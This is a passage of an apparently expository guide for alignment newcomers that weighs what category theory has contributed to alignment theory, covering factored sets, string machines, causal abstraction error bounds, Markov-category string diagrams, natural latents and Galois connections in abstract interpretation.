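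Category theory may still have helped with the central definition. A partition presents a set as a disjoint union of parts, while a factorization presents it as a product. In category theory, reversing every arrow in the definition of a product of sets gives the definition of their disjoint union. Garrabrant words his definition of a partition unusually to make this symmetry visible. But readers can understand factored sets without knowing about the symmetry, and when he explained on the AXRP podcast how he arrived at the framework, he described his worry about products, not a search for a dual.

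One idea from Cartesian frames, the short definition of a subagent, carried over as a statement about screening off. Once you know the team's official output, learning about a member's internal discussions tells you nothing more about the world. Unlike the original, this version treats the member and the world symmetrically, and Garrabrant thought something might have been lost.

So category theory was at most an indirect source here and a convenient way to explain the symmetry. The change of framework is also some evidence that it wasn't necessary, because Garrabrant knew the categorical tools well and did most of the work on the next framework without them. But working with those tools may equally have shown him which assumption to question.

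### The summit of 2021

In May 2021 the two communities met to find out what category theory could offer. Garrabrant, David Spivak and Andrew Critch organised the Finding the Right Abstractions summit, with funding from the Long Term Future Fund. Participants met online twice a week for three weeks, for three hours each time. Hirsh writes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that they wanted to learn how the other field thought about human flourishing and risks from AI, and to identify possible collaborations.

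Garrabrant spoke about factored sets and Wentworth about abstraction. Category theorists presented ways to model open systems, learning agents and disagreement between models. Valeria de Paiva discussed Chu spaces and a related category as models of problems and solutions.

Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as the official recorder, noticed that in informal conversations a safety researcher would propose a question or an approach, and a category theorist would question its main concept. For example, when someone said they wanted to control AI, a category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists, but in most conversations did not hear them go on to provide tools for the problem at hand.

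Hirsh argues in defence that mathematicians have often escaped paradoxes by questioning a concept. Bertrand Russell showed that assuming every description defines a set leads to a contradiction, so later mathematicians replaced that assumption with rules for building new sets out of old ones. Perhaps alignment theorists should likewise replace universal notions of truth or control with more specific structures. That hope is reasonable, but the set theorists' replacement came with usable rules. Hirsh's best example from the summit, Garrabrant's refusal to take variables as given, relied mainly on partitions.

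The summit was a first meeting, so it would be unfair to expect theorems from it. Hirsh suggested a second one, called Testing the Right Abstractions, where people from both fields would apply some of the proposals and see whether any worked well enough. This is close to Wentworth's test. Newcomers can also learn from the thermostat exchange that questioning a concept is useful when it leads to a better definition but otherwise irritating.

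### String machines

The next case comes from the learning-theoretic side of alignment theory. A theory of learning agents has to specify which hypotheses an agent can consider about its environment and how long it takes to learn which is right. Automata, which have a finite number of states and move between them as they read symbols, are a natural choice for the hypotheses. But the running time of many learning algorithms grows with the number of states, and even a simple rule can require a huge number.

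Suppose an agent reads strings over an alphabet of 20 letters and must check that every letter appears an even number of times. An automaton with two states, one for even and one for odd, can check one letter, so 20 of them can check all the letters with 40 states in total. The usual representation is a single automaton that checks all the letters at once. It needs a state for every combination of even and odd, which makes 2²⁰ states (a little over a million) and obscures the shorter description.

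In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024) develop Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 sketch of a language for building such machines from parts. They treat a string as an arrow, so joining two strings end to end is composition, as adding prices was in the haulage example. The basic part is a transducer, which reads a string and builds an output, and its core is a functor. Since functors preserve composition, reading a string in two pieces has the same effect as reading it all at once. Transducers can feed their outputs into one another, and a complete arrangement of them is a string machine.

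String machines are arrows in a category, so one string machine can build another, and a special component can then run it. Çataltepe and Kosoy use this to recognise palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. As the first machine reads a word, it adds a small checker for each letter to the front of a chain. Each checker removes the first letter of its input if that letter matches its own, and otherwise outputs an error symbol. The finished chain then runs on the original word. With "level", the checker for the last *l* comes first and removes the first *l*, and the rest follow in turn until no letters remain. No ordinary finite automaton can recognise all palindromes, because it would have to store an unlimited number of letters.

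The proved results are mostly about size. Çataltepe and Kosoy show that, under mild conditions, the total amount of data a fixed machine's parts read grows at most linearly with the size of the input, if the parts have finitely many states and the machine doesn't build other machines. They use this total as a stand-in for running time. They also show that it grows only polynomially with the number of transducers in a chain under certain conditions, mainly that only a logarithmic number of the transducers multiply the size of their input. If ten transducers in a chain of 1,000 double their input, they multiply the size of the original input by about a thousand. If all 1,000 doubled it, the output would be too large for any computer to store.

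They conjectured that machines of this kind which can't build other machines recognise only the languages that ordinary finite automata recognise, but gave just a sketch of a proof. If the conjecture is right, the simplest string machines describe some patterns more briefly than automata do but can't recognise any new ones.

Category theory contributed more to this framework than to Cartesian frames. Kosoy's basic component is a functor, and the idea of machines that build machines fits naturally into a category whose arrows are machines. Category theorists had already generalised automata in several ways, but Çataltepe and Kosoy say that the closest of these frameworks did not focus especially on finding economical representations. The two researchers brought that focus from learning theory.

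It is harder to show that category theory was necessary. The proofs mostly track how sizes add and multiply, and they don't depend on a deep theorem about categories. A category theorist would normally want to know whether the paper's central construction extends to natural transformations, but the paper leaves this unclear, and its main results don't depend on the answer. An older theory by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes also breaks automata into smaller parts and avoids the exponential growth, though Çataltepe and Kosoy say it doesn't extend to more powerful machines. Programming languages have long allowed programs to build other programs, so a computer scientist might have reached something similar from there.

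On Wentworth's test, the paper does better than a restatement because it proves results about the new language. But it was meant to give learning agents a better class of hypotheses, and it contains no learning algorithm that uses string machines. Çataltepe wrote it in a training programme for alignment researchers, with Kosoy as mentor, so a newcomer who knows enough category theory can contribute to this kind of work fairly early.

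### Errors that add up

Of these cases, causal abstraction has the clearest practical motive. A causal model predicts both what an observer will see if nobody interferes and what will happen if someone intervenes to set a variable to a particular value. One causal model is an abstraction of another if it describes the same system in less detail and its predictions about interventions agree with the other's. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network is computing, use this idea to say when a simple explanation of a network is correct, treating the network as the detailed model and the explanation as its abstraction.

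The two models usually agree only approximately, as with the averages in a pot of water. People also tend to simplify in stages, and want a guarantee that small errors at each stage can't add up to a large one. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) shows that the errors can add up this way under a common measure of error.

Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a room with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, and a temperature that takes values from 1 to 100. One simplified model ignores the second air conditioner, and a further simplification ignores the first as well. They measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When both air conditioners are at setting 100, the first step has an error of 0.22 and the second an error of 0.39. The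 total error is 1.52, well above the sum of the two, 0.61. In the original model, the temperature is above 1 in 39% of cases, while in the final model it almost never is. They also prove that two steps with arbitrarily small errors can produce an arbitrarily large total error.

They avoid the problem by using the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws an outcome from one distribution if it lands heads and from the other if it lands tails. The square of the distance is the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin toss. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. By this measure, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, less than their sum.

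This works for any two simplifications. Suppose the first has an error of at most *d* and the second an error of at most *e*. Replacing a prediction from the simplest model with the middle model's corresponding prediction, translated into the simplest model's terms, changes it by at most *e*. Replacing the middle model's part with the detailed model's version then changes that part by at most *d*. Translating the result can't make this change larger, because passing two distributions through the same process never moves them further apart on this measure. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the total change is at most *d* + *e*.

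Ten simplifications with errors of 0.02 each therefore have a total error of at most 0.2. The guarantee weakens over longer chains, and after fifty such steps the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never be greater than 1.

Rischel and Weichwald make the modest claims that category theory clarified which assumptions the result requires and that its diagrams made the proof simple. The assumption that a further process never increases the distance looks natural to a category theorist, but other reasonable measures of distance violate it. For example, if a translation stretches the scale of the outcomes, a measure based on how far apart the outcomes are will also increase.

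Category theory was convenient for proving the bound, but a probabilist could have proved it without category theory. It probably also helped lead to the result, because people trained to think about composition are likely to ask whether errors compose. They weren't the only ones asking, since others had already shown that exact simplifications compose, and in 2019 Sander Beckers and colleagues discussed the problem of combining approximations with abstractions. Still, the result gives modellers a reason to choose one measure of error over another, which is the kind of contribution that Wentworth found missing.

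### Abstraction as a natural transformation

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) later put the whole relation between two causal models into categorical terms. They treat each model as a functor and an abstraction as a natural transformation between functors. They prove that, for models that use ordinary probabilities, their definition agrees with a plainer one, which requires the two models' distributions under intervention to match.

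*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) starts from queries, which are questions that a model is used to answer, such as what happens to the outputs after a given intervention. You can translate a detailed input into coarse terms and answer the query with the coarse model, or you can answer a corresponding query with the detailed model and translate the result. If both routes always give the same answer, the translations form a natural transformation. The handover fees in the haulage example satisfied this condition.

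Researchers had proposed several definitions of causal abstraction without agreeing on when to use each. Lorenz and Tull show that many of these are special cases of their own. They also distinguish two kinds of abstraction that are easy to confuse. The first maps each coarse query to a detailed one. The second maps detailed queries to coarse ones, and may map several specific interventions on the detailed model to the same coarse intervention. Lorenz and Tull argue that the first kind is often more fundamental, although most researchers present their definitions in the second form.

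Most of this work organises existing ideas. People who didn't use category theory invented the main definitions, so for those definitions category theory was a convenience. It may be a valuable one if it saves interpretability researchers from arguing at cross purposes. In *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability* (November 2025), Ardalan asked category theorists about a well-known account of causal abstraction in neural networks and said it wasn't clear what the categories would be. Someone replied within a day with two papers, one by Rischel and Weichwald.

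Category theory is not yet a fully shared language for research on causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) and *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (2025) both draw on it, but they define categories, functors and natural transformations in supplementary material, which suggests that their readers aren't expected to know them. Lorenz and Tull discuss a related group of papers that also use natural transformations but turn causal models into functors differently and arrive at a different notion of abstraction. They leave the exact connection between the two approaches for later work.

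Lorenz and Tull get one new idea from the categorical perspective, which they say led them to consider a stronger kind of abstraction. Usually an abstraction only has to give matching answers to queries. In the stronger kind, each mechanism of the coarse model must also match an identifiable arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one. Lorenz and Tull prove when an ordinary abstraction of a standard kind meets this requirement. Englberger and Dhami's definition, after a correction, turns out to be a special case of the stronger kind, though they hadn't distinguished the two kinds.

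By the researchers' own account, then, the stronger condition came from category theory, but again the theory wasn't necessary, since one can state the condition as a list of equations between probabilities. The difference between the weaker and stronger conditions could matter for safety. An explanation might correctly predict a network's answers under every intervention in some chosen set, even though the steps in the explanation correspond to nothing in particular inside the network. An engineer who relied on that explanation to decide which part of the network to change could change the wrong one. Lorenz and Tull don't yet know how often typical abstractions meet the stronger condition, and interpretability researchers could help find out by testing it on networks they already understand.

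## String diagrams for probability and causation

String diagrams are a good choice for a newcomer who wants to learn just one part of category theory. They show processes as boxes joined by wires, with exact rules for when two diagrams mean the same thing. Diagrams of random processes look much like the causal models that statisticians use. Anyone who has taken a probability course knows most of the content and mainly has to learn the notation.

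### Boxes, wires and dots

In a string diagram, a wire stands for a variable, and a box stands for a process that turns an input into an output, possibly at random. Perrone (2022), in *Markov Categories and Entropy*, teaches the notation to readers who know no category theory. He draws the diagrams from left to right, though in many papers they run from bottom to top.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a sensor reports which side is up but is wrong 10% of the time. The sensor is a box. When variables have finitely many values, a box *f* is a table of conditional probabilities *f*(*y*|*x*) that add up to 1 for each input *x*. The toss is a box with no input, so it is an ordinary probability distribution. A bare wire is an identity arrow, which passes its value on unchanged.

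Joining the output of *f* to the input of *g* runs the two boxes in sequence. The probability of *z* given *x* is then the sum of *f*(*y*|*x*) × *g*(*z*|*y*) over every middle value *y*, as in the example of late lorries and empty shelves. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rate reads the first sensor's display instead of the coin. It shows the true side when both sensors are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

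Boxes drawn one above another run in parallel, and their probabilities multiply. If two sensors read separate coins and each is right with probability 0.9, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The category is monoidal because boxes can be placed in parallel, and symmetric monoidal if wires can also cross.

Another operation, copying, is drawn as a dot where a wire splits, and turns a value *x* into the pair (*x*, *x*). Discarding a variable is drawn as a wire that ends in a dot, and means adding up the probabilities over all its values, which statisticians call marginalising.

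A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category with these two operations, in which a few rules hold:

- Copying a value and discarding one of the copies is the same as doing nothing.
- Swapping the two copies changes nothing.
- To make three copies, it doesn't matter which of the first two you copy again.
- Running a box and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.

Copying and discarding must also be compatible with parallel placement, so that copying a pair means copying each of its members. Tobias Fritz gave the definition its current form in 2020, though other mathematicians had studied similar structures before.

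The last rule in the list has the most content. For finite tables, it means that the probabilities for each input add up to 1. In practice, it lets you delete a sensor from the diagram if nobody looks at its display. If the sensor sometimes knocked the coin over, deleting it would change other probabilities, so its box would need another output wire for the coin's new position.

### When two drawings are equal

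You can deform a string diagram without changing its meaning as long as you don't break a wire or change the order of the inputs and outputs (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2026, *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy*). Boxes can slide along their wires, so if two sensors work in parallel, it doesn't matter which you draw further to the left.

In ordinary algebra, it takes an equation to say that running *f* then *g* in parallel with *h* then *k* is the same as running *f* and *h* in parallel, followed by *g* and *k* in parallel. Someone doing a long calculation in symbols has to apply that equation repeatedly, but in a string diagram both sides are the same picture. Much of the practical appeal of string diagrams comes from skipping these steps.

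You can't slide a noisy box through a copy dot, because that move is not a deformation. If you copy the coin's position and read each copy with its own sensor, the two readings sometimes differ, but they never do if you use one sensor and copy its display. Fritz and Rischel (2019), in *Infinite products and zero-one laws in categorical probability*, call a box deterministic when this move is allowed. An engineer who treats two copies of the same AI monitor as independent monitors makes this move with a box that doesn't allow it.

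### Two readings of a hidden coin

In a string diagram of two sensors reading the same coin, the toss is on the left. Its output wire, *Z*, runs to a copy dot and splits in two. Each branch enters a sensor box, and the readings, *X* and *Y*, continue to the right-hand edge. *Z* itself doesn't reach the edge, because the coin is hidden.

You can turn any such drawing into a formula by writing one factor for each box, using the same letter on all branches of a copied wire, and adding over every variable that doesn't reach the edge. Here the result is

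P(*x*, *y*) = Σ P(*z*) P(*x*|*z*) P(*y*|*z*), summed over both values of *z*.

The probability that both sensors show heads is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. The probability that both show tails is also 0.41, so the readings agree with probability 0.82.

If the readings were independent they would agree only half the time, since each shows heads half the time. They become independent once someone knows how the coin landed. To draw this, add a third branch from the copy dot that carries *Z* straight to the edge. The coin is no longer hidden, so nothing needs summing, and the formula becomes

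P(*x*, *y*, *z*) = P(*z*) P(*x*|*z*) P(*y*|*z*).

*X* and *Y* are conditionally independent given *Z* if their joint distribution with *Z* factors into a diagram of this shape for some choice of the three boxes. This definition makes sense in every Markov category, including those without numerical probabilities.

A diagram that fits the data may still be wrong about causes. Because the coin is fair, someone who sees heads on the first display should be 90% sure that the coin landed heads. We therefore get exactly the same joint probabilities if the chain instead starts with a fair first reading, produces the coin's result from it with a 10% error, and then produces the second reading from the coin.

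The two diagrams imply different results if an engineer tapes the word "heads" over the first display. Replacing the box that produces *X* with one that ignores its input and always outputs heads represents this intervention. The second sensor would still show heads half the time in the original diagram, but 82% of the time in the chain. No amount of data from untouched sensors would distinguish the two diagrams, so people still need experiments or outside knowledge, as they do with ordinary causal models.

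### Comparison with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. In a string diagram, wires represent the variables and boxes represent the mechanisms that produce them. *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) shows that string diagrams can express every Bayesian network and gives a simpler way to find which variables are independent.

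Suppose an alarm *W* sounds whenever the two sensors disagree. The network has arrows from the coin to each reading and from each reading to the alarm. The usual way to check for independence is d-separation, in which you examine every path between two variables and treat a point on the path differently depending on whether two arrows meet there. You can get the same answer from a string diagram by discarding every output that the question doesn't mention and deleting any box that no longer has a use. You then cut the wires of the variables you are treating as known and check whether the other two are still connected.

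For example, to check whether the readings are independent given the coin, you discard the alarm's output and delete the now-unused alarm box. Cutting the coin's wire then disconnects the two sensors, so the readings are independent given the coin.

If you also know whether the alarm sounded, its box has to stay. Both readings are inputs to that box, so they are still connected after the cuts, and the method no longer guarantees that they are independent. Here they are dependent. If the coin landed heads and the alarm sounded, exactly one sensor is wrong, so learning that the first is right tells you that the second is wrong.

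Fritz and Klingler prove that this method agrees with ordinary d-separation on Bayesian networks. They also prove a converse for diagrams in which every variable is visible and all the boxes are of different types. A distribution fits such a diagram if it has all the independences the cutting method predicts. A single proof covers finite variables, Gaussian variables and most other continuous ones. It also covers models that record only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, which might interest alignment theorists who want worst-case guarantees.

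The notation has other advantages. A diagram can have an input with no assigned probabilities, such as a decision not yet made. One box can produce two correlated outputs, with no need to invent a hidden cause. The same box can also appear many times. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the same box turns the current state and action into the next state at every step.

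Fritz and Klingler acknowledge that ordinary networks have workarounds for all of these. A student who already knows Bayesian networks therefore gets clearer notation and a more general theorem, but can do little that they couldn't do before. Someone who wants to estimate probabilities from data will find far more software and worked examples for Bayesian networks.

### Theorems proved with diagrams

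Fritz and Rischel describe this way of doing probability as synthetic, like Euclid's geometry. Euclid stated how points and lines relate without defining them as sets of numbers, which a modern textbook would do. Similarly, people who work with Markov categories state rules for how random processes combine and derive theorems from those rules. They turn to the usual definitions, from measure theory, only to check that ordinary probability obeys the rules.

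Fritz and Rischel use this approach to prove two classical zero–one laws. Under Kolmogorov's law, an event has probability 0 or 1 if it depends on infinitely many independent variables but not on any finite number of them. One example is the event that the share of heads in an endless series of coin tosses settles down to a limit. The Hewitt–Savage law applies when the variables also have the same distribution, and gives the same conclusion for events that are unaffected by reordering finitely many of the variables. For example, the probability that the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often is either 0 or 1.

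The abstract version of a theorem can be useful outside probability. Fritz and Rischel also applied one of their theorems to a different Markov category and obtained a result in topology, which gives conditions under which a continuous function on an infinite product of spaces must be constant.

*De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and Perrone, 2021) proves a theorem that matters more for alignment. Suppose you believe that reordering finitely many tosses in an endless series of coin tosses doesn't change how likely the series is. De Finetti showed that this symmetry is enough to make your beliefs the same as if there were a hidden variable, a fixed but unknown bias of the coin, and the tosses were independent given that bias.

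The diagrammatic proof assumes that the category has conditional probabilities, distributions over distributions, and infinite sequences. Fritz and colleagues find it easier to follow than the standard proofs, though "still far from obvious". They also obtained a version they hadn't seen elsewhere, for processes with inputs. But they knew of no other category in which their theorem would give an entirely new result, and they hoped that later work would produce new theorems too hard to prove by traditional means.

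*Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability* (2025) covers the laws under which long-run averages converge, using a variant of Markov categories in which a process may be only partly defined. Most results in this area reprove known theorems in greater generality, so category theory has mainly been a convenience for ordinary probability so far.

### Adding up errors

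An equation between diagrams either holds or fails, but alignment theorists usually need to know how badly it fails. Suppose the two sensors share a power supply, and on 2% of tosses a power cut makes both show the wrong side. The readings are then no longer independent given the coin, so theorems about exact conditional independence don't apply, just as they wouldn't if the power failed on half of all tosses.

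We can measure the failure by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Here it is just under 0.02, so a model that ignores the power supply is off by less than two percentage points for any event. But including the power supply raises the chance that both sensors are wrong from 1% to almost 3% (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02), which would matter to an engineer who acts only when the sensors agree.

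The Rényi divergences are another family of measures. One of them depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities, which is about 3 here. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers on causal abstraction also use. The right measure depends on which mistakes matter, and category theory doesn't determine that.

Perrone replaces equality between diagrams with a measure of the distance between them. He shows that if the measure is total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or another Rényi divergence, the error of the whole diagram is at most the sum of the errors in its boxes. This doesn't hold in general for the Tsallis divergences.

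He can then recover familiar quantities as distances between diagrams. Suppose one diagram uses a single sensor and copies its display, while another uses two sensors. For a known side of the coin, the total variation distance between them is 0.18, the probability that the two sensors disagree. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a single reading. Comparing the pair of readings with a pair of independent ones gives their mutual information, about 0.32 bits.

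Suppose an engineer assumes a fair coin and a 10% sensor error rate, but the coin really lands heads 60% of the time and the sensors are wrong 12% of the time. The errors in the three boxes, measured by total variation, are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.02. The predicted 0.82 chance of agreement is therefore off by at most 0.14.

The sensors are just as likely to agree when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails, so the coin's bias doesn't matter and the bound on the error improves to 0.04. The true chance of agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79, so the actual error is 0.03.

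Computer scientists are turning such arguments into formal systems. *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (2025) gives rules for proving upper bounds on the total variation distance between two diagrams, and notes that some proofs give better bounds than others, as with the sensors. The rules are complete for one class of finite processes, meaning that they are enough to derive every true bound of this kind. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (2024) had already given rules for total variation distance in a setting where drawing two boxes side by side means that only one of them runs.

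Sarkis and Zanasi, whose work received some funding from the Safeguarded AI programme, give complete rules for the Kullback–Leibler and other Rényi divergences. They write *f* =_ε *g* when the distance from *f* to *g* is at most ε. The rules cover all finite processes when boxes drawn side by side are alternatives. When both boxes run, the rules cover only processes whose inputs and outputs are made of bits. This includes the coin and its sensors, but a traffic light with three colours doesn't fit directly.

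These systems help people combine errors, but someone must first find the error in each box. Estimating a sensor's error rate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 test readings, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. The diagram then shows that the chance of agreement is off by at most 0.04. An alignment theorist who knows only the diagrams can combine the errors but can't estimate them.

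### Natural latents

In alignment theory, these diagrams apply most directly to John Wentworth's natural latents, which are hidden variables that satisfy two conditions. Mediation means that the parts of the system are independent once you know the variable, and redundancy means that you can work out the variable from different subsets of the parts.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell give the example of a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out almost all information about how they were moving, but not their total energy. You can work out roughly the same energy from many different small regions of the gas. If the energy also accounts for all the information that distant regions contain about each other, it is a natural latent.

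The hidden coin meets the mediation condition exactly because its diagram has the required shape. With two sensors, it falls well short of the redundancy condition, since a single reading is wrong 10% of the time. But with 22 sensors, the majority of any 11 readings is wrong only about three times in 10,000, so the coin is very nearly a natural latent.

De Finetti's theorem provides an exact example of a natural latent. If a coin with an unknown bias is tossed forever, the tosses are independent given the bias, and anyone can work out the bias from the even-numbered tosses alone or from the odd-numbered ones. But with 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05, and halving that error takes 400 tosses. In a finite system, natural latents will usually be approximate, so the relevant versions of string diagrams are those that measure distance.

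Natural latents interest alignment theorists because the two conditions leave little freedom in the choice of variable. Suppose two minds study the same two-part system, and each finds a variable that satisfies both conditions exactly. Given the first mind's variable, the two parts are independent. You can calculate the second mind's variable from either part alone, so the two calculations are also independent given the first mind's variable, yet they always give the same answer.

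That is possible only if the answer isn't random. If each calculation gave one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, the two would disagree 18% of the time, like the two sensors. So the first mind's variable determines the second's, and the same argument works in reverse. The two minds have therefore found the same concept, apart from labels.

In diagrams, the proof mainly applies the definition of a deterministic box, so it is a good exercise for a newcomer. However, it assumes that both minds divide the system into the same parts.

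Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. A reader of their update objected that they had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory, and that the theory lumped together very different things, such as a particular rigid object and a general category like "tree". The proof about the two minds doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't show that the concepts people care about satisfy the conditions.

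### Why engineers draw boxes and wires

Wentworth and Lorell list string diagrams first among the likely next bottlenecks in understanding which abstractions suit physical systems. They observe that electronic circuits, dependency graphs and "pretty much every technical diagram" take this form, and ask why. They want a proof that string diagrams can express every natural high-level description or, if the diagrams can't, an account of what can. We can learn a lot from natural latents about which information must pass between the parts of a system, but less about how to represent it.

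One commenter suggested that the reason is a human limitation, since people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and nobody draws a diagram to explain why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would have too many arrows to follow. Chemists run a simulation instead, and textbooks explain its code, which does fit into boxes and arrows. Another commenter replied that a rougher explanation, of why it is −98°C and not −108°C, might be possible.

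The first commenter describes a selection effect. We mostly see diagrams of systems simple enough to draw, so the diagrams' popularity is weak evidence about other systems. The observation is also overstated, since maps and graphs of temperature against pressure are technical diagrams without boxes and wires. But the commenter's explanation doesn't rule out Wentworth and Lorell's. People may find circuits easy to understand because their parts interact through only a few wires.

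As posed, the question also has a trivial answer, because anyone can draw any process as a single box. A useful theorem would have to show when a system splits into many small boxes connected by a few wires that each carry little information. It might also explain when no such split exists, and methanol may be such a case.

AI models could provide some evidence about whether boxes and wires reflect structure in the world or only suit human memory. If the structure is in the world, many systems that can track thousands of interactions should learn it too; otherwise, they should often represent the world in other ways. Interpretability researchers could check this by looking inside trained networks, though they would have to avoid searching only for structure that people easily recognise.

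### Ten, thirty and a hundred hours

The estimates below are rough and are for someone already comfortable with conditional probability. Someone who isn't should learn that first, since every box in these diagrams is a table of conditional probabilities.

After about ten hours, a beginner should be able to turn a small diagram into a sum and back, and notice when someone has moved a noisy box through a copy. That is enough to read the first section of Perrone's paper and the overview by Fritz and Klingler, both of which are for readers who don't know category theory, and to follow the argument about two minds and their natural latents.

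After about thirty hours, the learner should be able to find independences by cutting wires, draw an intervention, and bound the error of a small model from the errors of its boxes. They could then try a paper closer to agent foundations, such as *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), which introduces the notation. It is about a principle from control theory. Roughly, a controller that successfully corrects for outside disturbances must contain a model of the system that produces them.

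A hundred hours should be enough for a newcomer to work through the diagrammatic proof of de Finetti's theorem and use the notation on a new problem. Proving new general theorems about Markov categories would take most people much longer. A realistic project is to redo the argument about the two minds, assuming that each part of the system gives the wrong value of the latent 1% of the time, and work out how far the two minds' concepts can then differ.

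## Adjunctions and Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

An adjunction is a pair of functors in opposite directions whose arrows correspond exactly. Most textbooks teach adjunctions through examples from algebra, but the version for ordered sets requires no algebra and has an established use in software safety. Another simple adjunction leads to Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which underlies many of the results on self-reference in alignment theory.

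### Rounding down

A whole number *n* is at most 3.7 exactly when *n* is at most 3. More generally, for any real number *r*, *n* ≤ *r* exactly when *n* is at most *r* rounded down.

Two maps are involved here. One takes each whole number to itself, now considered as a real number. The other goes back from the real numbers to the whole numbers by rounding down. In general, let *f* be an order-preserving map from *P* to *Q*, and *g* an order-preserving map from *Q* to *P*. They form a Galois connection if, for every *p* in *P* and *q* in *Q*,

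*f*(*p*) ≤ *q* exactly when *p* ≤ *g*(*q*).

Mathematicians call *f* the left adjoint and *g* the right adjoint. So rounding down is the right adjoint of the inclusion of the whole numbers in the reals. The inclusion also has a left adjoint, rounding up, because 3.7 ≤ *n* exactly when 4 ≤ *n*.

The choice between the two depends on which mistake is worse. If a freight company's software stores only whole tonnes, it should round a lorry's weight limit down and the weight of its load up.

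Each map of a Galois connection determines the other. Suppose *g* and *h* are both right adjoints of *f*. Since *g*(*q*) ≤ *g*(*q*), the definition gives *f*(*g*(*q*)) ≤ *q*, and applying the definition to *h* then gives *g*(*q*) ≤ *h*(*q*). The same argument with *g* and *h* exchanged gives *h*(*q*) ≤ *g*(*q*), so *g* = *h*.

### Six states and three lights

Suppose an electric lorry's battery has six possible states, numbered 1 to 6 from coolest to hottest. The driver sees only a light, which is green in states 1 and 2, amber in 3 and 4, and red in 5 and 6. Engineers have found that states 4, 5 and 6 are dangerous, and have to decide which colours should make the driver stop.

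The image of a set of states is the set of colours those states produce. The preimage of a set of colours is the set of all states that produce one of them. If *S* is a set of states and *T* a set of colours, the image of *S* is contained in *T* exactly when *S* is contained in the preimage of *T*, since both mean that every state in *S* produces a colour in *T*. Image is therefore left adjoint to preimage when sets are ordered by inclusion.

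The image of the dangerous states is amber and red. A set of colours covers every dangerous state exactly when it contains both, so amber and red form the smallest warning set that misses no dangerous state. The preimage of this set is states 3 to 6, so the driver will sometimes stop needlessly in state 3. No rule based on the light can avoid that without missing state 4, because the light is the same colour in both states.

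Preimage also has a right adjoint, which keeps a colour only if all of its states are in the set. For the set of dangerous states, it keeps only red. A driver who stopped only at red would never stop needlessly but would keep going in state 4. An engineer who wants safety therefore needs the left adjoint here.

Left adjoints also preserve unions. If one team finds that state 4 is dangerous and another finds that 5 and 6 are, each can translate its list into colours, and they can combine the results later. This doesn't work for intersections. Suppose one list contains states 3 and 5, another contains 4 and 5, and a state is dangerous only if it is on both. Only state 5 is, so the driver should stop only at red. But each list translates into amber and red, so a team that translates the lists before comparing them will also stop the driver unnecessarily at amber.

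With six states, all this is easy to see without a theory. But a computer program with a single 32-bit variable has more than four billion states, and each extra one multiplies that number by another four billion. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a way to check such programs by calculating with coarse descriptions of their states, and Galois connections are central to it.

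For example, suppose a variable *x* can only be 2, 3 or 7. A simple analyser might store only the smallest interval containing these values, from 2 to 7. If the program divides by 10 − *x*, the analyser calculates that the divisor lies between 3 and 8, which proves that this division is never by zero. If the program divides by *x* − 5 instead, the interval runs from −3 to 2, so the analyser has to warn of a possible division by zero, although the real divisors are only −3, −2 and 2. As with the amber light, the coarse description can cause false alarms but doesn't hide an error.

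Engineers have used an analyser of this kind, Astrée, to check Airbus flight-control software. This is a much better record than most applications of category theory have, but it only partly supports learning the subject. The Cousots worked with ordered sets, so a programmer can learn their method without learning category theory. An alignment theorist who wants coarse warnings about an AI system also still has to find out which of its detailed states are dangerous, and that is usually the harder problem.

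### From orders to categories

An order has at most one arrow from one object to another, so a Galois connection only has to specify when an arrow exists. Other categories can have many arrows between the same two objects. Functors *F* from *C* to *D* and *G* from *D* to *C* form an adjunction if, for all objects *c* in *C* and *d* in *D*, the arrows from *F*(*c*) to *d* correspond one to one with the arrows from *c* to *G*(*d*). The correspondence must also be natural, meaning compatible with composing further arrows on either side.

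The road map of Porto, Lisbon, Salamanca and Madrid gives an example. Before the freight company declared any journeys equal, a haulier could choose any prices for the four roads, and each choice determined exactly one price list for all ten routes. The left adjoint turns a road map into its category of routes. The right adjoint turns a category into a plain map of its arrows, ignoring how they compose. Algebra has many adjunctions like this, in which one functor builds a structure as freely as possible and the other forgets it.

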